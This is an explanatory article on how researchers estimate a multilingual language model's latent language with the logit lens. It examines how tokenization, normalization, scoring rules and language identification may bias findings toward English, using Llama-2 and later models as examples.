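# Tokenizer and Logit-Lens Effects in Identifying a Language Model's Latent Language

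## What is a latent language, and why did researchers conclude that it is English?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many languages, usually trained on text in which English far outweighs every other language. Between the prompt and the answer, the network operates on long lists of numbers. Researchers use a measuring procedure called a probe to test whether those numbers correspond to a human language. The language the probe assigns is called the model's latent language, and it is an estimate. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) treat the latent language as an unobserved variable that a probe can only estimate from the model's internal state, and they note that no ground truth exists for checking the estimate.

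Researchers usually estimate that a model trained mostly on English has English as its latent language. People believed this before anyone measured it. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) quote a 2023 news article that said the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. The idea is somewhat plausible, because developers often get better results in other languages when they translate the prompt into English first, and a network might learn to do the same internally. If it does, English habits of vocabulary, metaphor or emotional tone could affect its answers in every other language. Otherwise, there must be another explanation for how a model can use Estonian after seeing so little of it.

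### Tokens and bytes

A program called a tokenizer cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2, the family of open models from Meta on which this debate began, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from very small units and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a training corpus. Common strings end up as single tokens, while rarer words stay in several pieces, so it is called a subword tokenizer. It runs on SentencePiece, software designed to learn from raw sentences without first dividing them into words, which suits languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words (Kudo and Richardson, 2018, *SentencePiece*).

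Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is too small to hold every character of every script, so it uses byte fallback. Computers store a character as a sequence of one to four bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary with one token for each value can spell out any character, as *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) explains. Some scripts need byte fallback far more than others. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that the original Llama vocabulary, which Llama-2 inherited, covers fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. Every other Chinese character is split into three or four byte tokens, which are also used for other scripts. The character 花 ("flower") has its own token, which will matter below.

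### Hidden states and the logit lens

For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the vector for token position $i$ after layer $j$. The update $f_j$ depends on the hidden states at that position and all earlier ones, so information about a word in the middle of the prompt can reach the end. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, and the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192.

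After the last layer, the model uses its hidden state, a vector, to predict the next token. It rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponentiated value by the sum of all of them.

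Since a hidden state has the same number of entries at every layer, a researcher can apply this last step too early. Doing so is the logit lens:

$$p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)$$

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, after finding that the middle layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, decode into sensible guesses that converge on the final prediction. The lens needs no training. The final hidden state equals the intermediate one plus all the updates that later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those updates to zero.

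According to *interpreting GPT*, intermediate hidden states can be decoded because each layer only adds to what it receives, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Successive hidden states therefore tend to keep the same coordinate system, the one that $U$ expects at the end, but nothing guarantees this. The post notes that a network whose layers each rotated the vector before working on it could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, yet its intermediate states would decode into gibberish. Whether the lens gives a readable result therefore depends partly on how the model happens to arrange its numbers, and even a readable result reveals only the part of a hidden state that affects token scores.

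### The Llama-2 experiment

Wendler and colleagues used this tool to look for a latent language in Llama-2, which suited them because its training data are overwhelmingly English. Touvron and colleagues ran an automatic language classifier over the corpus, which classified 89.70% of it as English and 0.13% as Chinese. German, the largest of the other languages, made up 0.17%. Another 8.38% was unidentified, part of it program code. Because the corpus contains two trillion tokens, 0.13% is still about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, enough for the model to handle simple tasks in the language.

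The logit lens gives a probability for every token, but it does not sort tokens by language, and many tokens belong to several languages. The string "an", for example, occurs in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore built prompts with one obvious next word, which they already knew in each language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They found 139 such words and translated them to get smaller sets in German, French and Russian. From these sets they removed any word that begins with the same token as its English translation, such as French "photographier", which shares its first token with "photograph".

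With these words they set the models three tasks. In the translation task the prompt lists four French words, each with its Chinese equivalent, and then a fifth without one:

Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

The label 中文 means "Chinese", and the model should complete the open quotation with 花. The repetition task has the same layout but gives the word in Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy it. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word in a short description, such as "ball" in a sentence about something people use to play soccer and basketball. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions in English, and the researchers machine-translated them into the other languages. They had obtained the French, German and Russian words from the English ones in the same way, so much of the test material originated in English. For Chinese as the output language, there were 353 translation prompts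 (120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian) and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks.

At every layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden state of the last prompt token, where the model is about to produce the answer, and recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower". They called these the probabilities of Chinese and of English, so "English" in this experiment means the English version of one particular word. For languages whose words often lack a token of their own, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. The two probabilities need not sum to one, because the other 31,998 tokens also have some probability.

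### Noise, then English, then Chinese

All three model sizes show the same pattern in the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" receives noticeable probability, and the distribution over tokens is close to uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a maximum of about 15 for 32,000 tokens. Around the middle layers, the probability of the English word rises sharply and the entropy drops steeply. The probability of the Chinese word rises slowly, overtakes that of the English word as the latter declines, and climbs steeply over the last five layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, on the translation task, the distribution stays close to uniform from layer 1 to layer 40, English leads from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese leads in the last ten layers.

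The prompt in the running example contains no English. It gives a French word and asks for the Chinese equivalent, yet the intermediate layers decode to "flower". Across the translation prompts, the probability of the answer in the input language stayed at zero throughout. This rules out the explanation that the middle layers simply hold the word the model has just read and the lens decodes it.

Wendler and colleagues also drew a map of how the 70-billion-parameter model translates German into Chinese. They placed tokens and hidden states on a plane, with each hidden state close to the tokens it makes probable, and connected each prompt's successive hidden states with a line. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another, and the lines passed through the English cluster on their way to the Chinese one. The map adds less evidence than it seems to, because its distances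 come from logit-lens probabilities, so whatever distorts the curves distorts the map in the same way.

The pattern held for German, French and Russian as output languages, and also in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. The one exception came when Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word. The probability of the Chinese token then rose together with that of the English token or even before it, with no earlier English phase. Copying alone cannot explain this, because repetition in German, French and Russian still went through English first, though less markedly. Wendler and colleagues suspected the tokenizer, because all of their Chinese words were single tokens, while many of the German and French words and most of the Russian ones were not. Their own small test on Estonian, which has hardly any whole-word tokens, complicates that explanation. The exception is narrow, but it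 shows that not every output must pass through an English phase, and it hints that how a tokenizer splits a language's words can affect which language is identified as latent.

### A concept space that leans toward English

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama-2 as working in a "concept space", where a hidden state represents the idea of a flower along with other information, such as the context and the language in which the answer is due. On this reading, the model does not translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. English words lie closest to the concept space because the model saw so much English in training.

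Their main reason was geometric. Using a measure they call token energy, they found that only a small part of a middle-layer hidden state points in directions that affect token scores, and that this part stays small until just before the switch to Chinese. The logit lens does not detect the rest, so calling the whole state "English" based on the part it does detect would ignore most of what the state contains.

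The researchers illustrated the idea with a three-dimensional toy model in which all vectors lie on the surface of a globe. The tokens sit around the equator, with English ones toward the left and Chinese ones toward the right. The front-to-back axis represents the concept, which in their example is how sweet something is. The vertical axis holds information, such as the context or the language of the answer, that does not affect the token scores at that layer but that later layers can still use. A hidden state begins at the north pole, away from every token, while the early layers assemble pieces of words into larger units of meaning. In the middle layers it turns toward the right concept, and English tokens score highest because the toy model gives them a stronger component along the concept axis than Chinese tokens. Over the last layers the state moves along the equator to the Chinese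 word. On the way, it passes closer to English words than to Chinese ones, but it does not need to stop at an English word.

The researchers concluded that English may still count as a pivot, "but in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense." They offered their sketch only as an explanation consistent with the curves. They acknowledged that they understood little about the real structure of the concept space, which has thousands of dimensions, that their tasks were toy-like, and that anything that does not contribute to predicting the next token appears only as noise in a logit-lens analysis.

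The headline result spread more widely than its qualification. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave Wendler and colleagues an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024, and decoding the middle layers became a common way to identify a model's latent language. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, decodes the hidden states at each layer with the logit lens, joins the tokens into whole words, runs a language-identification program on them, and averages the results into a curve for each language. This method does not need a known answer, but it still relies on the logit lens for its first step.

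Other evidence does not depend on decoding. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. In Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer model from Google, they copied states from runs translating into English into runs translating into another language. At layers 15 and 16, this switched much of the output to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence. The sentence's meaning began to transfer only at layer 17. They concluded that a default English signal appears first, followed by content and then the choice of the actual target language. The claim that models work in English therefore still has support, although an English signal without content is different from a representation of an English word such as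 "flower".

### Three claims behind one plot

The English hump in the middle of Wendler and colleagues' curves is compatible with at least three claims, and the literature often slides from one to another. A little algebra helps to keep them apart. When one divides the lens probability of "flower" by that of 花, the softmax denominators cancel, and what remains is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{flower})}{P(\text{花})} = (u_{\text{flower}} - u_{\text{花}}) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

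where $u_{\text{flower}}$ and $u_{\text{花}}$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. English leads whenever this number is positive. The number is a product of something about the hidden state and something about the two rows, and the plot displays only the product.

The strongest claim is that the model computes in English. The hidden state at layer 50 would hold the English word, or something that serves the same function, and the later layers would produce 花 from it. Removing the English word should then make the model worse at producing the Chinese answer. The logit lens alone cannot support this causal claim, because it reads a copy of the hidden state without changing the model's run. Low token energy does not refute the claim either, because the part of the hidden state visible through the lens may be small and still be the part that the later layers use.

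Wendler and colleagues settled on a weaker claim, that the model's concepts lie nearer to English tokens than to others. On this view, the later layers work from the concept and need not depend on the English word itself. "Flower" scores well only because its row points in a similar direction to the concept. The bias could still matter to users if English usage has mostly shaped the model's idea of a flower, or of something more loaded such as honour or family.

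Another possibility is that the readout favours English tokens regardless of what the hidden state contains. This could happen when a word has no token of its own. Such a word has no row in $U$, so the researcher must score it by its fragments, while its English equivalent gets a whole-word score. 花 and "flower" each have their own token, which makes Chinese the test language least affected by this problem. A bias could also arise because the model learned $U$ for use on final hidden states, but the lens applies it to earlier ones. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens, even where it gives usable output, systematically puts more probability on some vocabulary items than the final layer does. They did not sort those items by language, so their finding does not show whether this bias favours English.

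These last two claims are not clearly distinct. Saying that concepts lie "nearer to English tokens" already means comparing them with the rows of $U$, which the English-heavy training shaped as much as any other part of the network. A bias toward English in those rows is a fact about the model when the model uses them after the last layer, but it becomes an artifact when a researcher applies them to layer 50 and takes the result to be the language in which layer 50 works.

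## How does a hidden state become a verdict of "English"?

To identify a hidden state as English, a researcher has to apply the logit lens, assign some of the tokens to languages and compare their probabilities. Most of these steps can bias the result toward English even if the model has no preference for it. The example is still the "fleur" prompt, where the correct answer is 花 and its English version is "flower".

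### Which tokens count as English

A model can begin the same word in several ways. It might produce "flower" as one token or start with "fl" and continue from there, and Llama-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for a string with a space before it and the same string without one. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched the vocabulary for every token that could be the first token of the correct word $w$ in language $\ell$, and added up the probabilities of those tokens:

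$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{START}(w)} P(t)$$

This sum is the starting-token score. For "flower", the set START(w) has eight entries: "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. For 花, it has two: the character's own token and a byte token for the first of the character's three bytes.

Some of these entries are weak evidence for the word in question. The token "f" also begins "from", "fire" and thousands of other words, so English gets credit whenever the lens assigns probability to any of them. The byte entry has the same problem, because the first byte of 花 also begins about four thousand other characters. Still, stray probability can enter the English score through six short prefixes, but the Chinese score through only one byte.

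A prefix can also belong to two languages. For example, "f" and "fl" begin both French "fleur" and English "flower". If a model about to write "fleur" puts a probability of 0.6 on "fl", French and English both score 0.6. Wendler and colleagues dropped such words when French was the output language. Bayazit and colleagues, who use the same score on newer models, did not drop a word just because its English and target-language forms share a prefix.

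The sum also grows with the number of words a researcher accepts as correct. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) adds up probabilities over synonyms in 13 languages. This counts the probability a model gives to a synonym such as "blossom", but a language with a longer list of synonyms has more words contributing to its total.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and show how large these effects could be. Suppose that a hidden state favours neither language, so that "flower" without a space, "flower" with a space and 花 all receive the same logit $z$, and ignore the other entries. The softmax denominator cancels, and the ratio of the English score to the Chinese score is

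$$\frac{e^{z} + e^{z}}{e^{z}} = 2$$

English leads by 2 to 1 because it has two full spellings. Now suppose that the target word has no token of its own and the researcher has to score it by its first piece. That piece begins many unrelated words, so its row in the unembedding matrix has to suit all of them and may match the idea of a flower less closely. If it scores 2 logits lower, its probability falls by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4:

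$$\frac{e^{z} + e^{z}}{e^{z-2}} = 2e^{2} \approx 14.8$$

The ratio is now about 15 to 1. If a researcher counts only these two languages, English gets 94% of the total.

On the logarithmic scale, this advantage for English is $\ln 2 + 2 \approx 2.7$, so English ranks higher until the hidden state favours the target word by more than 2.7 logits. If each layer moved the state toward the target by a quarter of a logit, the lens would still show English for ten layers after the state had begun to favour the target language.

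A constant head start could not by itself make English rise and then fall, but it could if the model works out the concept first and the language of the answer later. When the concept appears, every language's word for it scores higher, and the English word scores highest because of its head start. When later layers add the target language, the target word overtakes the English one. This would produce the hump that Wendler and colleagues found even if the model never preferred English.

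This is a doubtful explanation of their Chinese result. All of their Chinese words have their own tokens, so the 2-logit penalty does not apply, which leaves only the factor of two. Even that is probably too high, because the prompt ends with an open quotation mark, and a token with a leading space is unlikely to follow one. A twofold advantage is also small compared with the difference between the curves, where English rises sharply and Chinese grows slowly. For words without their own tokens, the penalty is a guess and could even be an advantage, because a shared first piece collects probability from every word that begins with it.

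### What normalization changes

Most versions of the logit lens include the model's final normalization. In Llama-2, the calculation for coordinate $i$ of a state with $d$ coordinates is

$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_i = g_i \cdot \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

The denominator is one number for the whole vector, so dividing by it scales all logits by the same factor. This changes how concentrated the distribution is but not the ranking of the tokens. Training sets a separate gain $g_i$ for each coordinate, however, and unequal gains can change which token ranks first.

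A made-up example with two coordinates shows both effects. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2), the English token's row is (1, 0) and the Chinese token's row is (0, 1). Without normalization, the logits are 3 and 2, and the English token is 2.7 times as probable as the Chinese token. Dividing by the denominator, about 2.55, gives logits of 1.18 and 0.78, which makes the English token only 1.5 times as probable. If the first coordinate also has a gain of 0.5 and the second a gain of 1, the logits become 0.59 and 0.78, and the Chinese token leads.

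Something like this happens in real models. *VISIT* (2023) compared token probabilities in GPT-2 before and after a normalization step at the entrance to layer 16. "Microsoft" and "The" both started with high probability, but "Microsoft" rose and "The" fell, which suggests that the step does more than strengthen already likely tokens. However, this normalization was inside the network, and the comparison did not involve languages. The final normalization's gains raise the same problem as the unembedding matrix, because the model learned both for final hidden states.

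If we ignore the gains, normalization gives every hidden state the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 90 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The rows of the unembedding matrix vary in length, and Wendler and colleagues report a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. A logit equals the length of the row times the length of the state times the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.1, making a row one standard deviation longer therefore raises its logit by $90 \times 0.23 \times 0.1$, or about 2, as much as the penalty in the invented example. The reported figures cover the whole vocabulary rather than each language, so they do not show whether English tokens have longer rows.

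Trinley and colleagues decode the hidden state "before layer normalization", which they say aligns better with the final outputs. Their formula multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, with no normalization step. This avoids the problem with the gains, but the model's own prediction does pass through the final normalization, so a lens that omits it need not match the model's output even at the last layer. Without normalization, the length of the state also affects the probabilities. Doubling it doubles every difference between logits and squares every ratio between probabilities, so a lead of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 although the state points in the same direction. If hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, the language signal will appear to strengthen for that reason alone.

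The effect of omitting normalization depends on how the researcher uses the logits. The formula in *LinguaMap* also omits it, but the method keeps only the most probable token at each position. Rescaling all logits by the same factor cannot change which token that is, although omitting the normalization's gains can. Bayazit and colleagues include the final normalization, so the same percentage of English may not mean the same thing in their plots as in Trinley and colleagues' plots.

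### Cut-offs and rescaling

Researchers often clean up the language scores before comparing them. Trinley and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.1 "to reduce false matches". This is sensible when short prefixes pick up stray probability, but it also removes real probability from languages that have only a little. Suppose English scores 0.30 and four other languages score 0.08 each. The four together outscore English, but only English passes the threshold, so the layer looks purely English. If researchers apply the threshold to individual tokens before adding them up, a language with two tokens at 0.07 also disappears, although its total of 0.14 would have passed.

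Trinley and colleagues' main comparison mostly withstands this objection. They compared Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which had more balanced multilingual training, with the mainly English Llama 3.1-8B. When translating from English into Chinese, Aya-23 showed several languages in layers 20 to 27, while Llama 3.1 showed mostly English. Across 54 translation tasks, the two models differed significantly on 8 of the 13 languages. A threshold can only hide languages, so it did not produce the variety in Aya-23. The threshold may have exaggerated the contrast between the models, because a language missing from Llama 3.1's plot could have scored anywhere between zero and 0.1. Even in Aya-23, English scored significantly higher than the other languages.

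Rescaling has the opposite problem, because it enlarges small scores. Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw starting-token scores, but to calculate how concentrated the language estimate is, or how often it differs from the language of the task, they divide each score by the total over a list of candidate languages:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{s(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} s(\ell')}$$

Here $s(\ell)$ is the starting-token score of language $\ell$. The rescaled scores always sum to one, even if the original scores were almost zero. If a hidden state carries no information, each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has the same probability. "Flower" has eight starting tokens and scores 8/32,000, while 花 has two and scores 2/32,000. Together they have about 0.03% of the probability, but after rescaling English has 80% and Chinese 20%. The first half of Llama-2's layers are close to this case. Wendler and colleagues did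 not rescale, so their curves correctly stay near zero there.

The rescaled estimate also depends on the list of candidate languages. When Bayazit and colleagues expanded the list from 9 to 21 in open-ended text, the leading language generally had a smaller share and differed from the prompt's language more often. When comparing models at different stages of training, they counted a switch to another language only if that language had a share of at least 0.6, to avoid treating small fluctuations as meaningful. A similar rule for starting-token scores would exclude near ties but would still accept the empty state with 80% English.

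The same distribution can give different results under these rules. In an invented example, "flower" has a probability of 0.09 without a space and 0.06 with one, 花 has 0.11 and its first byte 0.01, and the remaining 0.73 is spread thinly over unrelated tokens.

| Scoring rule | English | Chinese | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the starting tokens | 0.15 | 0.12 | English |
| Add up, then rescale to two languages | 56% | 44% | English |
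| Drop tokens below 0.1, then add up | 0 | 0.11 | Chinese |
| Keep only the most probable token | none | 花 | Chinese |

Averaging over prompts then hides how much the scores vary between prompts. A mean English score of 0.4 at some layer could come from a score of 0.4 on every prompt, or from scores near 1 on two prompts in five and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the model may treat some words differently from others.

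### How much of the state the lens misses

All of these scores depend on the part of a hidden state that affects logits. To see how there can be another part, imagine that every row of the unembedding matrix lay in one flat subspace. Any hidden state could then be split into a component $a$ inside the subspace and a component $b$ at right angles to it. The product of any row $u$ with $b$ is zero, so

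$$u \cdot h = u \cdot (a + b) = u \cdot a$$

The lens would return the same probabilities whatever $b$ contained, although later layers could still use it.

Real rows do not lie in a flat subspace, so Wendler and colleagues measured how closely a state lines up with them. Their measure, token energy, starts from the squared cosine between the state and each of the $v$ token rows, averaged over the vocabulary. With $\hat{u}_t$ for the row of token $t$ rescaled to length 1, this average is

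$$A(h) = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{t} \frac{(\hat{u}_t \cdot h)^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

In a space of 8,192 dimensions most pairs of vectors are nearly at right angles, so $A(h)$ would be small even for a vector that looked exactly like a token. Wendler and colleagues therefore divided it by the average value that the token rows themselves receive:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{A(h)}{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{s} A(\hat{u}_s)}$$

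A token energy $E$ of 100% means that the state lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. When the 70-billion-parameter model translated into Chinese, the energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as the lens output switched from English to Chinese.

Squaring these percentages gives 4% in the middle layers and 9% at the end. If the rows lay in a flat subspace and spread evenly over it, $E^2$ would be exactly the share of the state's squared length inside that subspace. The lens would then miss 96% of the squared length in the middle layers and 91% at the end.

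The real matrix has no direction that is completely invisible in this way, because its rows span all 8,192 dimensions. But the quarter of directions along which the rows vary most accounts for half of their variance, and the top 54% accounts for 80%. Information along the remaining directions still changes the logits, but only slightly.

Even at the end, when the model is about to write 花, the state's energy reaches only 30%, so low energy is not unique to the layers that decode into English. This weakens Wendler and colleagues' argument that low energy indicates a concept space. The rise after layer 70 is better evidence for one, because it suggests that the model turns toward specific tokens only then.

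### Identifying the language of decoded text

The starting-token score needs a prompt whose next word the researcher already knows, which rules out most ordinary text. The alternative is to decode the hidden state into text and have a program identify the language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applies the logit lens to open-ended text, such as a French story about a boat on a lake, and takes the most probable token at each layer and position. This method needs no list of correct answers, but it ignores every token except the top one. If French has five plausible continuations with a probability of 0.1 each and English has one with 0.12, the result is English, even though French has about four times the total probability. Adding up tokens can favour a language with many tokens, while taking the top token can favour one whose probability is concentrated in a single token,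 and English can benefit from both.

A single token is also very little text to classify. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) uses the language-identification program langid.py to sort decoded tokens into Japanese, Chinese and English. The study leaves out translation between Japanese and Chinese because the two share characters, which often makes a token's language unclear. For example, 花 means "flower" in both. The same ambiguity complicates Trinley and colleagues' report of Japanese activity during translation into Chinese, although they used a dataset built to minimize shared tokens. Because English is the only one of the three languages normally written in Latin letters, a fragment in Latin letters will also tend to be labeled English, whatever language it comes from. Some of these fragments may be spellings of the target word, since *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues,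 2025) found that intermediate layers often decode into a Latin-letter spelling of a word that the model later writes in another script.

*LinguaMap* tries to avoid the ambiguity of single tokens by rebuilding words before identifying their language. While the model generates an answer of $M$ tokens, the method decodes the top token at every position of a given layer, producing a second sequence of $M$ tokens. A language identifier then compares the letters of each rebuilt word with stored profiles of many languages. A piece such as "an" is easy to identify once it is part of a longer word.

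The model never wrote this second sequence. Each hidden state depends on the text the model actually produced, not on the token the lens decoded at the previous position, so neighbouring word pieces may not belong to the same word. When they don't, the method can build a string that belongs to no language, but the identifier still has to divide a total probability of one among the languages it knows. In Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, English led from the early layers regardless of the prompt's language, and the target languages began to rise only after layer 55. In Llama-2, the lens returned near-uniform noise in the early layers. If the same holds for Qwen, part of the early English may come from the identifier labelling noise as English.

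The procedure does not return English for every model, however. In Bloom-7.1B, a model designed for many languages, *LinguaMap* found that English scored below 0.1 throughout when the whole prompt was in another language. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese scored between 0.4 and 1 up to layer 10, with French and Spanish slightly lower. The first three are easier to detect because an identifier can recognize them from their scripts. But French and Spanish share an alphabet with English and still scored higher than English in Bloom, so the strong English reading in Qwen must partly reflect a difference between the models or their vocabularies.

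Qian and Scherrer warn that language identification may be unreliable on short outputs in closely related languages. In their lens analysis of Gemma-3-4b, they instead added up the token probabilities within each of three groups: tokens in a given script, tokens with letters that only one of two related languages uses, and English function words such as "the". When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, Latin-script tokens already had about half the probability in the first 15 layers. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens had only 5 to 10% through layer 23. This early difference may simply reflect how many tokens of each script the vocabulary contains.

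At layer 16, Latin script had 56% of the probability, while English function words had 1.2%. A researcher who equated Latin letters with English would have reported a strong signal at a layer where counting only function words gives almost none. Although the output was supposed to be Nynorsk, the function words rose to 47% at layer 22 before falling to 3% by layer 33. This rise is harder to attribute to the alphabet, but it could partly come from the English source sentences in the prompts. Wendler and colleagues' French-to-Chinese prompts exclude that explanation.

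Bayazit and colleagues identified language both by checking for known answers and by using a language identifier. For open-ended text, they started from the middle of a prompt, generated short continuations from intermediate hidden states and classified them with GlotLID, an identifier that covers many less common languages. They generated the continuations either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing five samples from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. With the plain logit lens, this approach gave English substantially more probability than the starting-token score did. They suggest that English words remain easy to decode when the method does not limit the choice to known translations. However, they used single-word translations for the starting-token score and exam questions for the identifier, so the gap may come partly from the tasks.

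## Does English win because more English words have their own token?

The English phase might come from the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than from the model's computation. If a word has no token of its own, the logit lens has to score it by its pieces, which may put it at a disadvantage. A language's vocabulary coverage is the share of its words that have their own token. If English has the highest coverage, it could lead for that reason alone.

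Low coverage could also change the model itself. When the tokenizer splits a word, the model has to combine the pieces before it can use the meaning, and it has to write the word one piece at a time. Wendler and colleagues meant this kind of effect when they wrote that tokenization "forces latents through an English-biased semantic space" ("latents" are hidden states). In that case, the English signal would be real, and the tokenizer would be one of its causes.

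### Coverage in the Llama-2 experiment

Because copied Chinese words were an exception, Wendler and colleagues suggested that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens. The table lists their results alongside each language's token coverage. It includes their small Estonian test, which they ran only on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Output language | Test words with their own token | Copying a word | Translating a word |
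|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 of 139 (100%) | Chinese rises with English or before it | English first |
| French | 31 of 56 (55%) | English first, but less markedly | English first |
| German | 45 of 104 (43%) | English first, but less markedly | English first |
| Russian | 15 of 115 (13%) | English first, but less markedly | English first |
| Estonian | 1 of 99 (1%) | Estonian passes English in the intermediate layers | English first |

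The first four rows fit the suggestion, but they show only one language behaving differently from three others. Estonian does not fit. It has almost no whole-word tokens, so it should show the longest English phase, but in copying it behaves most like Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues call copying a purely syntactic task. A model that represents an Estonian word poorly might copy its pieces without representing its meaning, leaving no concept for the lens to decode as English. This cannot explain the Chinese result, because Llama-2 represents the Chinese test words well enough to translate into them, so the two exceptions may have different causes. The scoring method may also have favored Estonian, since almost every Estonian word gets its score from short pieces that begin many other words.

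Missing tokens cannot explain why English comes first in translation into Chinese and in the Chinese cloze task, because every test word has its own token in both English and Chinese. Missing tokens could still make the English lead larger in Russian or Estonian.

The rest of the Estonian test is less informative. In translation, the lens decoded the correct English words until the final layers, as it did for the other languages, but the model gave the right Estonian answer much less often. In the cloze task, its success rate was 0% after the last layer but, oddly, slightly above zero in the intermediate layers. Wendler and colleagues thought that accepting synonyms, or having people rather than GPT-4 write the descriptions, might raise the rate.

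### What the choice of words leaves out

Suppose that $c$ is the coverage in a set of test words, $L_{\text{own}}$ is the average English lead on words that have their own token, and $L_{\text{split}}$ is the average lead on words that the tokenizer splits. The average lead in the whole set is

$$L = c\,L_{\text{own}} + (1 - c)\,L_{\text{split}}$$

According to the coverage explanation, $L_{\text{split}}$ is larger than $L_{\text{own}}$. In the Chinese set $c$ is 1, so the curves show only $L_{\text{own}}$ and can't be used to estimate $L_{\text{split}}$ for Chinese. In the Russian set $c$ is 0.13, so the curves mostly show $L_{\text{split}}$. Comparing the two languages does not isolate the effect of coverage, because $L_{\text{own}}$ and $L_{\text{split}}$ could both differ between Chinese and Russian for other reasons.

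Wendler and colleagues chose only Chinese words with single tokens, which makes their sample unrepresentative. Tokenizers keep common strings whole, so the sample is full of short, common words such as 山 ("mountain") and 雪 ("snow"). Many ordinary Chinese words have two characters, like 音乐 ("music"), and could enter the sample only if the vocabulary had one token for the pair. The Chinese curves show English's lead only when token coverage is equal, so they don't establish how far it leads in Chinese generally.

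The researchers required all 132 English words in the repetition set to be single tokens. The experiment therefore compares English at 100% single-token coverage with Russian at 13%.

Comparing words within French or within German would be better than comparing languages. One could plot the 31 French words that have their own token separately from the 25 that do not, and do the same for the 45 German words that have their own token and the 59 that do not. The model, language and prompts would stay the same within each comparison. Word frequency would still confound the comparison, because words with their own token tend to be common, and the model has probably learned common words better.

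### Coverage in newer vocabularies

Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is small by later standards. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.2 and 151,665 for Qwen 2.5, measured from the public tokenizer files.

The first two Gemma generations have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary can include more whole words from every language, but the extra tokens may not be divided equally among languages.

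Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, took 1,000 common English words and their translations into six other languages, and counted how many in each language a tokenizer keeps as a single token. They tested six tokenizers, including those of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. English had by far the most single-token words in every tokenizer, and Hindi had the fewest. Chinese also had many, especially in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

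They also counted the average number of tokens per word in running text, and this average puts a floor under coverage. If a share $s$ of the words are single tokens and every other word takes at least two, the average $f$ is at least $s + 2(1-s)$, so

$$s \geq 2 - f$$

The table gives the averages of Nayeem and colleagues for news text, with the floor that follows from each in brackets.

| Tokenizer | English | French | Spanish | Chinese |
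|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22 (78%) | 1.42 (58%) | 1.36 (64%) | 1.89 (11%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.23 (77%) | 1.67 (33%) | 1.61 (39%) | 1.89 (11%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.25 (75%) | 1.68 (32%) | 1.61 (39%) | 2.40 (none) |

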